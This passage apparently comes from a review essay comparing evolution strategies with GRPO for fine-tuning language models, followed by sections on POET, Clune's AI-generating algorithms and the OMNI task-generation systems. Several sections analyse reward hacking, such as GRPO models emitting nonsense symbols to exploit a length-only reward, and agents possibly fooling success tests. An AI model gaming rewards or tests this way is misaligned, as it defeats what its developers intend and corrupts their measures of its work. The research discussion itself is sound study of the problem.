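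The results also give no reason to expect that fine-tuning a language model with an evolution strategy would make it easier to inspect. The Picbreeder networks were probably tidy because they grew gradually and evolved without a target. Such fine-tuning instead starts from a model already trained by gradient descent, leaves its architecture unchanged, and optimizes a fixed reward.

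## Experiments on language models: evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

Since 2025, several teams have fine-tuned the same language models with both an evolution strategy and gradient-based reinforcement learning, usually GRPO. For each question, GRPO samples several answers from one model, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and uses backpropagation to make the better answers more likely. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to help judge the answers. An evolution strategy randomly changes the model's weights instead of randomizing its choice of words.

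### Accuracy on puzzles and mathematics

Qiu and colleagues mainly used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They trained seven models on 200 puzzles, tested them on 2,000 others, and gave every method the same number of scored answers. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved, as reported in the paper's February 2026 revision, which they presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The GRPO column gives the best of three versions. Dr. GRPO is a variant that omits one of GRPO's normalisation steps.

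| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

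The evolution strategy scored highest on all seven models, using the same settings for each. But its lead depends heavily on which GRPO implementation it is compared with. The smallest Qwen model solved at most 0.5% of the puzzles when trained with one implementation and 13.0% with another, close to the 14.4% it solved with the evolution strategy. Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of settings per model for the weaker implementation and used the default settings for the stronger one, so more tuning might have narrowed the gap further.

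Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found the opposite result. They used Qiu and colleagues' evolution program and trained two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored three to four percentage points higher than the evolution strategy on all four tasks with Qwen 1.5B, and higher on three of the four with Llama 1B. On Countdown with Llama, GRPO reached 37.6% and the evolution strategy 15.2%.

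On that Llama model, Qiu and colleagues report 16.8% accuracy for the evolution strategy and Abdi and colleagues report 15.2%, but their GRPO results differ widely, at 14.9% and 37.6% respectively. This suggests that Qiu and colleagues' GRPO runs fell well short of what the method can do, at least on that model. The scores are not strictly comparable, though, because Abdi and colleagues report the highest accuracy reached during training.

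In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, William Hoy, Binxu Wang and Xu Pan found little difference in accuracy between evolution strategies and reinforcement learning. They trained a Qwen model with four billion weights on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. On Countdown, the model scored 75.1% after 100 steps of an evolution strategy, 78.6% after 300 steps, and 74.5% with GRPO. On a harder mathematical test, Qiu and colleagues' evolved models scored between 76.6% and 80.6%, and three published models trained by reinforcement learning scored between 78.0% and 80.6%. Qiu and colleagues had picked their evolved models partly by their scores on the test itself, which gave those models a small advantage.

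The methods therefore reach similar accuracy when both are well tuned, so a difference in their side effects is less likely to come from one method having learned more.

### The conciseness test

The claim that evolution strategies hack rewards less rests on one small experiment. Qiu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights to give short answers. The training set had only two prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, with the target answer "8". The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with the target answer "No". The reward was

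R = −|length of the answer − length of the target|

so it depended only on the number of characters. A model that answers "7" to the sum earns as much as one that answers "8", and so does a model that prints a single meaningless symbol.

Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned this exploit and produced short strings of nonsense symbols, but only when the penalty for KL divergence was absent or very weak. KL divergence measures how far a fine-tuned model's outputs have moved from the original model's. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the original's, over text that the fine-tuned model writes. If the fine-tuned model gives a word a probability of 0.8 and the original gave it 0.4, that word contributes log 2, or about 0.69. Developers often multiply the KL divergence by a coefficient, β, and subtract the result from the reward to keep the model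 close to its starting point.

The evolution strategy had no such penalty, and none of its runs produced nonsense. The table shows averages over up to four runs on eight test prompts, with rewards rescaled so that 1 is the best possible.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | no |
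| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | no |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | no |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | no |

Qiu and colleagues stress that the evolution strategy avoided the exploit while reaching a similar reward to GRPO with little or no penalty. However, their averages exclude the runs that hacked the reward, so they compare the evolution strategy only with GRPO runs that also avoided the exploit. The paper does not report how many runs hacked the reward or how high those runs scored. If those runs scored much higher, they had optimised the reward harder than the evolution strategy did.

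The average reward of 0.919 could still have risen. A rescaled reward of 0 stands for an answer 2,000 characters away from the target length, so the answers were still about 160 characters off on average. Most of the evolved models' answers scored close to 1, so a minority of long answers must account for much of this gap. Longer training might have removed the long answers without producing nonsense, or it might have led to the exploit.

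The table also shows that GRPO reached 0.911 without nonsense with β set to 0.0167. The penalty, a standard safeguard, was therefore enough here, although a developer would have to search for the right value of β, and the model moved further from the original. Without a penalty, the two methods do differ, but the evidence comes from one model, one exploit and two training prompts.

### Whether exploits are fragile

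Qiu and colleagues give two explanations. One is their argument about averaging over nearby models, which assumes that models near a hacked solution rarely score well.

The other explanation is that the evolution strategy is less likely to find an exploit in the first place. GRPO chooses every word partly at random, so over a long series of answers it has many chances to print a nonsense symbol that earns a reward, and backpropagation then makes that symbol more probable. The evolution strategy's copies of the model always choose the most probable word, so they print nonsense only if the noise in their weights makes it the most probable output. This would give less protection against an exploit that the model already tends to use, since the copies could produce it without a chance change in their weights.

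The explanation about neighbours assumes that exploits are more sensitive to changes in the weights than intended solutions are. But a reward function does not distinguish between the two, and there is no general reason to expect exploits to be more fragile. In the conciseness test, the opposite could be true. Any single character earns full reward for the sum, but only one is correct, so a change to the weights that swaps one symbol for another would spoil the correct answer and leave the exploit intact.

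A rare exploit can also steer the search. Suppose one of 30 noisy copies finds an exploit and scores far above the other 29, which all score the same. Its z-score is 5.4 and each of the others gets −0.19, however large the gap. With the learning rate at half the noise scale, the next update moves the model about 9% of the way towards that copy. Later copies will find the exploit more often if the region around it is broad, but may lose it if the region is narrow. Experiments would be needed to show how many real exploits are narrow.

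A researcher could measure this directly by adding noise to the weights of a GRPO model that hacks its reward and one that doesn't, then comparing how fast their rewards fall. The existing runs don't settle the question, because Qiu and colleagues saw no hacking at any of their three noise scales, from 0.0005 to 0.0015, and so had no trend to measure. They also raised the learning rate together with the noise, which would have made a trend hard to interpret.

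Some evidence suggests that exploits learned under gradient training can be detected in the weights. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the main direction of the weight changes shifted much more in runs that hacked the reward than in clean runs. Restricting the gradients to the directions of a clean run delayed the hacking. This suggests that the exploits lay in a different direction from honest learning, but not that they were more fragile. The same check would be harder with an evolution strategy, because almost all of its changes to the weights are random.

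### Loss of earlier abilities

Abdi and colleagues looked for catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier abilities, by training Qwen 1.5B on Countdown and repeatedly testing it on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. With the evolution strategy, accuracy on Countdown levelled off after about 200 steps, but accuracy on HellaSwag kept falling, to about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, accuracy on HellaSwag stayed stable.

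Hoy, Wang and Pan trained their model on the four tasks one after another, with 100 evolution steps for each. They switched off GRPO's KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain any advantage GRPO had in preserving abilities. After the last task, the evolved model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had dropped by 3.7 percentage points, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen by 0.8 points. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the evolved model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

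The evolved model also got worse at Countdown, the first task it had learned. Its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 64.9% while it learned the other three tasks, averaged over three runs that varied widely. With GRPO, accuracy on Countdown rose slightly, from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with Llama 3B, it fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with the evolution strategy and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO.

### A random walk through the weights

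The two methods differ far more in their final weights than in their scores. Training on Countdown with the evolution strategy moved the Qwen model's weights 87.28 units from their starting point, compared with 1.00 for GRPO, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. GRPO left 88% of the weights practically unchanged, while the evolution strategy left only 4% so.

Almost all of the extra movement is what one would expect from chance. Consider a weight that has no effect on the reward. At each step the program changes it by the learning rate α times an average of N random numbers, each multiplied by a copy's z-score. Because the squares of the z-scores average 1, this average has a variance of 1/N, and the change in the weight has a variance of α²/N. The variances of independent changes add up, so T steps over d such weights give the expected squared distance stated earlier:

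α²dT/N

For the Qwen model, α is 0.00075, d is about four billion, T is 100 and N is 30. This gives

0.00075² × 4,000,000,000 × 100 / 30 = 7,500

and the square root of 7,500 is 86.6, less than 1% below the measured distance. The table continues the calculation through the later tasks.

| After training on | Total steps | Predicted distance | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
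| Mathematics | 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| Reading comprehension | 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The formula uses no information about the tasks, so the close match means that nearly every weight behaves as if it had no effect on the reward. Qiu and colleagues had seen signs of this earlier on Countdown, where the sizes of their models' weight changes were almost the same as a random walk would produce, even though the models had improved greatly.

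Comparing the drift with the noise in a single copy makes it less surprising that the model still works. With σ at 0.0015, each noisy copy lies about 95 units from the model, roughly the distance the model drifts in 100 steps. The copies can evidently still solve many of the puzzles at that distance, or their scores would be uninformative. But the program scores them only on the training task, so it doesn't test whether other abilities survive. After 400 steps, the model has drifted nearly twice as far as the noise moves a copy.

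A random walk also explains why HellaSwag scores could keep falling in Abdi and colleagues' experiment after Countdown had levelled off. Once there is little left to learn, the gradient shrinks, but the random movement continues at the same rate. According to the formula, this movement would cover half the distance with four times as many copies, a quarter of the steps or half the learning rate. Hoy, Wang and Pan saw the effect of the number of steps in practice when performance on earlier tasks fell sharply with 300 steps per task, but much less with 100.

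The two methods still seem to find the same kind of solution to the tasks. Hoy, Wang and Pan mixed the weights of the evolved model and the GRPO model in proportions of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25. The mixtures scored about as well as the two originals and sometimes better, so there was no barrier of low accuracy between the two solutions. This counts against the idea that evolution strategies find exotic solutions to ordinary tasks. However, the result applies only to accuracy on the trained tasks, and two models with no such barrier between them can still behave differently on everything else.

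### Drift or overfitting

In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Yunpeng Ba, Zhi Zheng and colleagues also found that the weights of evolved models moved 41 to 44 times as far as those of GRPO models, but they saw little forgetting. They trained three models on school mathematics and tested them on five other tasks, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 answers was correct. By this measure, the evolved models improved on average and the GRPO models got worse. This supports their view that overfitting, rather than the distance the weights moved, caused the forgetting in Abdi and colleagues' experiment.

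They also tested which changes mattered by resetting more and more of the changed weights to their original values, starting with the smallest changes. Accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable until only a small share of the changes remained. Most of the movement in the weights evidently contributed nothing to the task, which fits the random walk.

Counting the best of 32 answers can miss forgetting, because a model can get worse at a task and still solve it once in 32 tries. When Ba and colleagues scored single answers, the evolved Qwen 7B averaged 59.6% across all six tasks, compared with 60.1% for the original model and 61.0% for the model trained with GRPO. The loss is small, but it shows that changing the measure can reverse the models' ranking.

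Hoy, Wang and Pan report evidence that drift can harm a model without overfitting. Moving the model in a random direction, which can't cause overfitting, lowered its MMLU and IFEval scores about as much as moving it the same distance in the direction the evolution strategy had taken. GRPO's direction did more harm than either over the same distance, but GRPO moves the model so little that the total harm stays small. Running an evolution strategy with random scores would be a cleaner test, because it would keep the drift and remove any overfitting.

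In *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) question whether "forgetting" is the right word. They report that performance on earlier tasks often recovers as training continues, and that reinforcement learning can cause similar drops. The recovery could happen if random movement disturbs an ability without erasing it, because later movement can partly undo the disturbance. But a developer has to release the model at a particular step, when performance may not have recovered. Schweighofer and Qiu both belong to Cognizant AI Lab, which has produced much of the evidence in favour of evolution strategies for language models. Ba's team is not part of that lab, so its finding of little forgetting is useful independent support.

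### Two findings about KL divergence

The KL results also look contradictory. Qiu and colleagues found that evolved models stayed closer to the original than GRPO models did, and took this as a sign that the evolved models had kept their earlier abilities. Hoy, Wang and Pan found that the evolution strategy disturbed the model's outputs more broadly.

The two teams' results differ mainly because they measured KL divergence on different prompts. Qiu and colleagues used short questions like those in training. Hoy, Wang and Pan's results agree with theirs on the trained task. After training on Countdown, the KL divergence on Countdown was 0.21 for the evolution strategy and 0.38 for GRPO. On tasks that the model had not yet trained on, the evolution strategy had the higher divergence, with 0.13 against 0.04 on chemistry and 0.13 against 0.05 on reading comprehension.

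Over the whole sequence of tasks, the average change on the other tasks was 53% of the change on the trained task for the evolution strategy and 23% for GRPO. The evolution strategy's random walk may explain the difference, because random movement slightly affects outputs of every kind, while GRPO changes few weights and mostly affects the outputs that earned the reward.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence for the random walk. The percentages varied greatly among the three runs, and one GRPO run on chemistry changed the model's reading answers enormously. In the single run with Llama, training on Countdown changed the chemistry and reading answers slightly less with the evolution strategy than with GRPO. The safest conclusion is that we can infer little about the rest of the model's behaviour from a low KL divergence on the trained task.

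### A wider range of answers

Evolution strategies seem to have a clearer advantage when a model can try a problem many times. Researchers measure performance over repeated tries with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Suppose a model solves one problem on 60% of its tries and another on 10%. Its average pass@1 is 35%, and its average pass@32 is about 98%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 100% and lowers it on the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 50% but average pass@32 falls to 50%.

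Reinforcement learning often makes successful answers more probable at the expense of rare ones that may also be correct. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Conor Hayes and colleagues at Cognizant compared it with evolution strategies on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The models trained by reinforcement learning usually did better when allowed one try. With about two or more tries, the evolved models did better, and their lead grew with the number of tries. Given enough tries, some models trained by reinforcement learning did worse than the original model, but the evolved models never did.

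Ba and colleagues found the same trade-off in separate experiments, in which both methods used equal computation. The table gives their averages over six tasks for Llama 3B.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| Evolution strategy | 45.9% | 80.4% |

Hayes and colleagues also counted the problems that a mathematical Qwen model could solve before fine-tuning but not afterwards. Across three tests, the model lost the ability to solve 24 problems with the evolution strategy and 106 with reinforcement learning. The evolved model could also solve more new problems, 84 compared with 52, so it did not keep its old abilities merely by learning less. The comparison is not fully controlled, because another team trained and published the reinforcement learning model.

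The two models also differed in how consistent their wrong answers were. On more than a quarter of the 106 problems that it lost, the reinforcement learning model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time, so it would look certain to a person who asked the same question several times. The evolved model's wrong answers varied more, which would give that person a reason to distrust them.

A wider range of answers could help or hurt safety. Training that preserves rare correct answers might also preserve rare harmful ones. These experiments measured only whether answers to mathematics, coding and knowledge questions were correct, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

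### Matching confidence to correctness

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy to train what it calls metacognition. The model answers a question directly and, separately, gives a "meta answer" about its own knowledge. Training aims to make the two agree, so that the model claims to know an answer when it does and admits when it does not.

Ordinary gradient training handles one example at a time, which makes it awkward to reward a relation between two separate outputs. An evolution strategy can collect both outputs from a noisy copy of the model over many questions and give the copy a single score for how well they agree, without needing the score's derivative. Alignment researchers want models to be honest about their uncertainty, so this convenience gives them a practical reason to be interested in the method. A flawed measure of honesty would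 still be open to exploitation, however. For instance, a copy could raise its agreement score by answering badly and reporting low confidence, unless the score also rewarded correct answers.

### Tests of safety that are still missing

Qiu and colleagues write that models fine-tuned with an evolution strategy are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. They infer this from the conciseness test and earlier work on robustness, but did not test it. Qiu has also named safety alignment as a possible future use of the method. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured whether safety training, such as learning to refuse dangerous requests, survives better under an evolution strategy than under GRPO.

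The existing results are mixed. In Hoy, Wang and Pan's experiment, the evolved model got better at following instructions and worse at recalling knowledge, and refusal could behave like either. Random drift in the weights might destroy refusal if it depends on a few sensitive directions. If the model stores refusal redundantly, it might easily survive the drift, and might survive better than under a method that sharpens the model's answers towards whatever earns the most reward. A researcher could test this cheaply by taking a model with safety training, fine-tuning a separate copy on mathematics with each method until both reach the same accuracy, and counting how often each copy still refuses harmful requests.

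There also appears to be no published test of evolved weights in environments built to study reward hacking. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) is the closest. It studies models that look for loopholes in simulated institutions, and compares reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search that uses the same reward function. A language model combines and mutates written strategies, and the program keeps those that score best. The model's weights don't change during this search, so the comparison can't show whether an evolution strategy would produce a model that exploits rewards more or less often than reinforcement learning does.

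*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) provides suitable environments by adapting small grid-based worlds, originally designed for AI safety research, so that language models reliably hack the reward in them. It concludes that the hacking results from capable models optimising a flawed score rather than from particular training choices. If so, models trained with an evolution strategy should also hack these rewards once they are optimised hard enough. If Qiu and colleagues are right about fragile exploits, these models should do so less often than models trained with GRPO at the same reward.

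## POET and the proposal for AI-generating algorithms

POET makes its own tasks, unlike the experiments on language models, in which researchers chose the tasks and wrote the rewards. Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley developed POET at Uber AI Labs in 2019. A few months later, Clune presented it as an early step towards AI-generating algorithms.

### How POET makes obstacle courses

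POET trains simulated two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional world. Each walker's network has fewer than 3,000 weights. Its inputs are 24 measurements, including distances to the terrain ahead, and its outputs drive the motors in the hips and knees. The walker earns reward mainly for moving forward. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the attempt ends. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved if the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230, which requires fairly efficient walking.

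Every course has its own walker. A short list of numbers describes the course: the ranges of stump heights, gap widths and step heights, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with one flat course and a walker with random weights. In each iteration, every walker takes one step of an evolution strategy on its own course, using 512 noisy copies. From time to time POET also makes new courses:

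1. A course can have offspring once its walker scores at least 200 on it.
2. POET makes 512 mutated copies of such courses. A first mutation might add gaps up to 0.8 units wide, and each later one can raise or lower the limits on their width by 0.4.
3. Each new course gets a copy of its parent's walker. POET discards the course as too hard if this walker scores below 50, and as too easy if it scores above 300.
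4. POET ranks the remaining courses by novelty, which is the average distance between a course's numbers and those of the five most similar courses it has admitted so far.
5. Starting with the most novel course, POET tries all the current walkers on it, gives it the best one, and repeats the difficulty test. It admits the first few courses that pass.

In the main experiments, POET kept 20 courses active and retired the oldest to make room for new ones. Small mutations and the difficulty test keep each new course close to what some walker can already do. For example, it takes at least 14 generations to get from flat ground to a course with gaps 6.0 units wide.

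At regular intervals, POET also tests every walker on every other active course, both unchanged and after one step of the evolution strategy on that course. If a walker from another course scores higher than the course's own walker, a copy of it replaces that walker.

### A transfer that helped

In one run, the walker on the original flat course learned to move forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET created a variant of this course with small stumps and started it with a copy of the crouching walker, which kept stumbling. Over several hundred iterations, the copy learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, POET tried the standing walker on the flat course, where it beat the crouching one and replaced it.

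The standing walker then improved further on flat ground and reached a score of 349. When Wang and colleagues trained the crouching walker on the flat course for 3,000 iterations without transfers, it never stood up and reached only 309. Crouching was a local optimum, a behaviour that small changes make worse even though a better one exists. It worked badly on the stumps, so the walker had to learn to stand, which also turned out to be better on flat ground.

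In each of three runs, POET checked about 19,000 times whether a visitor should take over a course, and around half of the checks led to a replacement.

### Training on the same courses without POET

Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had solved and used the same evolution strategy to train new walkers on them directly, with five runs per course.

| Course | Best score in five direct runs | POET's score |
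|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 | at least 230 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 | at least 230 |
| High stumps | 13.6 | at least 230 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 | at least 230 |
| Gaps and stumps together | 19.2 | at least 230 |

The directly trained walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of a difficult obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling.

A tougher control used a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult courses that started on flat ground. At each stage, every obstacle setting either stayed the same or moved one mutation step towards the target course, and the walker advanced once it scored 200. The walker got as many training steps as POET had used on the target and its line of ancestors.

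Wang and colleagues graded the target courses by how many of three thresholds they met: stumps at least 2.4 units high, gaps at least 6.0 wide, and roughness of at least 4.5. A standard "hardcore" version of the task has values of 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0. The curriculum often solved courses that met one threshold, but it failed on those that met two or three. POET solved some courses that met all three, but none when transfers were switched off.

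The comparison favours POET partly because Wang and colleagues chose the target courses from those it had already solved. POET cannot be directed towards a particular course, and they acknowledge that it might never reach one specified in advance. The curriculum also wasn't given extra computation to match what POET used on its other branches, although a walker that has settled into freezing may not benefit much from more training. The controls do show that POET can reach some difficult courses that direct training and a simple curriculum can't.

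### Enhanced POET

The original POET could combine only a few kinds of obstacle, and it measured novelty by hand-chosen parameters of those obstacles. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) removed both limits. It used a version of NEAT to evolve CPPNs, the pattern-drawing networks behind Picbreeder, and used these to draw the ground. Each CPPN takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there, so in principle it can produce a landscape of any shape.

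Under the new measure, a course is novel if the walkers rank in a different order on it than on other courses. POET tests all current and past walkers on the course, clips their scores to upper and lower limits, and converts the scores to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the third of three walkers keeps one leg raised. This wastes energy on flat ground, so their ranks there are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. On a course with high stumps the raised leg helps, and the ranks become −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4. A slightly bumpier course that leaves the order unchanged has a distance of 0 from flat ground, even though it looks different.

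This measure needs no knowledge of obstacles, so it could work for tasks other than walking. On the original courses it took 82% more computation than the hand-designed measure to produce the same variety.

Enhanced POET also made transfers harder. A walker from another course now had to beat the best of the current walker's last five scores, both before and after a training step. Replacements fell from 50% to 22% of checks, but POET solved equally difficult courses with about a fifth less computation. Many of the original replacements had probably resulted from lucky scores.

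To measure whether POET was still producing new challenges, Wang and colleagues used ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. It counts the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for every walker so far and that POET later solved. In the original POET, ANNECS levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, as the program ran out of new combinations of obstacles. In Enhanced POET it was still rising at 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses that took longer to solve, and they expect obstacle courses to run out of new challenges eventually. The result is good evidence of longer innovation within one kind of task, but not that the process could continue forever.

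Wang and colleagues also repeated the controls with PPO, the gradient-based method. They took 15 target courses from five runs of Enhanced POET, some from early in a run and some from the middle or end. They tuned PPO's settings on three of these courses, but direct training with either PPO or the evolution strategy still solved early courses and none of the late ones. A curriculum that gradually changed the ground from flat to its final shape also did significantly worse than POET on the late courses.

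The evolution strategy and PPO both failed on their own, and POET's advantage came from the changing set of courses. Wang and colleagues didn't use PPO to train the walkers in POET, so these experiments can't show whether gradient-based training would have worked as well there as the evolution strategy did.

POET as a whole accumulated many skills, but each walker's network remained a specialist. Wang and colleagues took the walkers from the first 80 courses of one run and tested each on all 80. None could solve most of the courses, and walkers from later courses often failed even on earlier ones.

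### Clune's three pillars

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) compares two ways of producing general AI, which he loosely defines as AI at least as smart as humans. On the "manual" path, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then combine them. Clune lists more than 50 possible building blocks, including memory, attention and planning, and calls the list very incomplete. Combining them would be difficult because a block that works well with some others may fail with the rest. This step might take a dedicated team years, in a project like the Apollo programme.

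An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would learn these building blocks instead. Clune divides the work into three "pillars".

One pillar is the automatic search for architectures, which NEAT and its successors had begun. By 2019, such searches had found networks that set records on standard image-recognition tests.

Another pillar is learning the learning algorithm, or meta-learning. An outer training process changes a network so that it becomes better at learning new tasks. For example, it can look for starting weights from which the network can learn any task of a certain kind in a few steps of gradient descent. It can also train a recurrent network, whose earlier activity feeds back into it. This activity carries information about what has happened so far, so the network can learn during a task while its weights stay fixed.

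The remaining pillar, which includes POET, is generating the environments in which agents learn, including their rewards. Clune considers it the hardest and least studied of the pillars. A program could generate environments that prepare an agent for a chosen test, but Clune doubts this would work for a goal as distant as general intelligence. An IQ test can't guide a search that starts with bacteria, because all the bacteria would score zero. Clune therefore prefers open-ended search, in which general AI might eventually appear as the solution to one of the environments.

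Clune has no firm answer for how to score the environment generator itself. He suggests rewarding it for environments in which agents make progress and in which experience from earlier environments helps them learn faster. The second condition is meant to exclude tasks that are difficult but arbitrary.

None of the pillars requires evolution, and Clune objects to calling AI-GAs an "evolutionary approach". Gradients can also drive the outer process. Clune's group did this with Generative Teaching Networks, in which a teacher network produces training data for a student network. After the student has trained, backpropagation through its whole learning process improves the teacher. The resulting images looked nothing like digits, but a student trained on them learned to recognise real MNIST digits four times faster than one trained on MNIST itself. Clune also avoids the label for a tactical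 reason, because many machine-learning researchers had already dismissed evolutionary methods.

The worry about training on tasks that no person wrote applies to AI-GAs even when gradient descent sets all the weights. Clune's paper discusses such risks in a section on safety.

### The argument from evolution on Earth

Clune argues that an AI-generating algorithm can work because Darwinian evolution, a simple process with no plan, produced the human mind. He also points to the history of machine learning. Researchers used to design the features that computer vision systems looked for, such as edges and textures, but from about 2012, networks that learned their own features overtook these systems. Clune expects learned architectures, learning algorithms and training environments to overtake hand-designed ones in the same way.

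Earth proves that such a process is possible, but is weak evidence of how likely the process is to succeed. People could only have arisen on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so they would observe one success even if almost every other attempt had failed. Clune doesn't claim to know the odds, and lists the likelihood that intelligence will emerge among the questions that AI-GAs might help answer.

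The main practical objection is the amount of computation required, since evolution took a whole planet and billions of years. Clune replies that researchers would not need to copy evolution in detail. They could identify what made it productive, such as a growing variety of niches and organisms that move between them, and build only that into a program. Clune predicts that this would reduce the computation by orders of magnitude and that computers would keep getting cheaper. An outer process that needs a lot of computation could still be worthwhile if it produced an agent that learned new tasks from few examples, as people do.

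Clune concedes that nobody knows how much computation the AI-generating path would need, and that the manual path uses less. He still thinks the AI-generating path is more likely to reach general AI first, though he is highly uncertain.

POET supports part of this answer, since transfers between niches made training more effective. But one run of Enhanced POET took 12 days on 750 processor cores, or about 25 years on a single core, and produced tiny networks that could walk over particular landscapes. The reduction in computation that Clune predicts depends largely on principles that researchers had not yet found.

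### Language models that choose and write tasks

One thing missing was a way to tell a worthwhile task from a trivial one. An agent can learn to collect two pieces of wood, then three, then four, and make measurable progress forever without learning much. Researchers had tried to define novelty or interest with formulas, but agents found ways to score well with trivial variations.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to help choose which tasks an agent practises. The program first estimates learning progress on each task by comparing the agent's recent success rate with a slower-moving average. A task that the agent always fails or always solves shows no progress, so the agent rarely practises it. The program then gives the language model a description of the game and a list of what the agent can already do, and asks which other tasks are interesting. It multiplies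 the sampling weight of every task the language model judges boring by 0.001.

They tested this in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent could choose from 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones, such as collecting more of the same item, and 1,023 impossible ones. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks made from short instructions. The table shows the median number of tasks, across ten runs, that the agent learned to complete at least 20% of the time.

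| Choice of tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The language model's judgement clearly helped, and in most comparisons it did about as well as a perfect list of the interesting tasks. But Zhang and colleagues had created the boring tasks by simple rules, such as changing a number, so the correct answers were fairly obvious. The experiment didn't test the harder problem of judging which unsolved problems will lead to further discoveries.

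In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) let language models write the tasks as well. One model proposes a task in words, drawing on examples of similar tasks that agents have solved or failed. A model then writes code for the simulated world, the reward and a separate test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it. A check discards tasks too similar to earlier ones. The agent starts as a copy of one that solved a related task and trains with DreamerV3, a gradient-based method. If the agent fails, the language model can make the task easier or change the reward.

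In one example, agents had learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The program combined the two into a harder bridge, and an agent learned to cross it too. After an agent failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks had no box.

The most impressive variety of tasks came from a run of 200 iterations in which no agent trained. To save computation, Faldor and colleagues assumed that an agent would solve every task. This run shows that a language model can keep inventing varied tasks, but not that agents can learn them. The researchers also did five shorter runs in which agents did train. In the one they describe in detail, agents solved 16 tasks and failed six.

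The success tests were also imperfect. When 50 people judged whether agents had completed their tasks, their judgments matched the test results 72.7% of the time. Faldor and colleagues say the success test is less open to reward hacking than the reward, because the agent doesn't train on it. But the program uses the test to choose which agents to keep as starting points for new tasks. If an agent wrongly passes, later agents can inherit its behaviour, so some selection for fooling the test remains.

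OMNI-EPIC could build worlds only inside one physics simulator. Faldor and colleagues mention another approach, Genie (2024), which trains a neural network to generate game environments directly. They note that such work had focused on creating worlds and did not adapt them to what an agent was learning.

Unlike evolution on Earth, both OMNI systems rely on language models that learned from human writing. Clune's proposal allowed for such help and suggested giving an environment generator access to the internet. Using human writing probably saves a great deal of computation, and it may keep the tasks understandable to people. It also weakens the argument from Earth, since evolution had no earlier civilisation to draw on.

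### How much of the programme works

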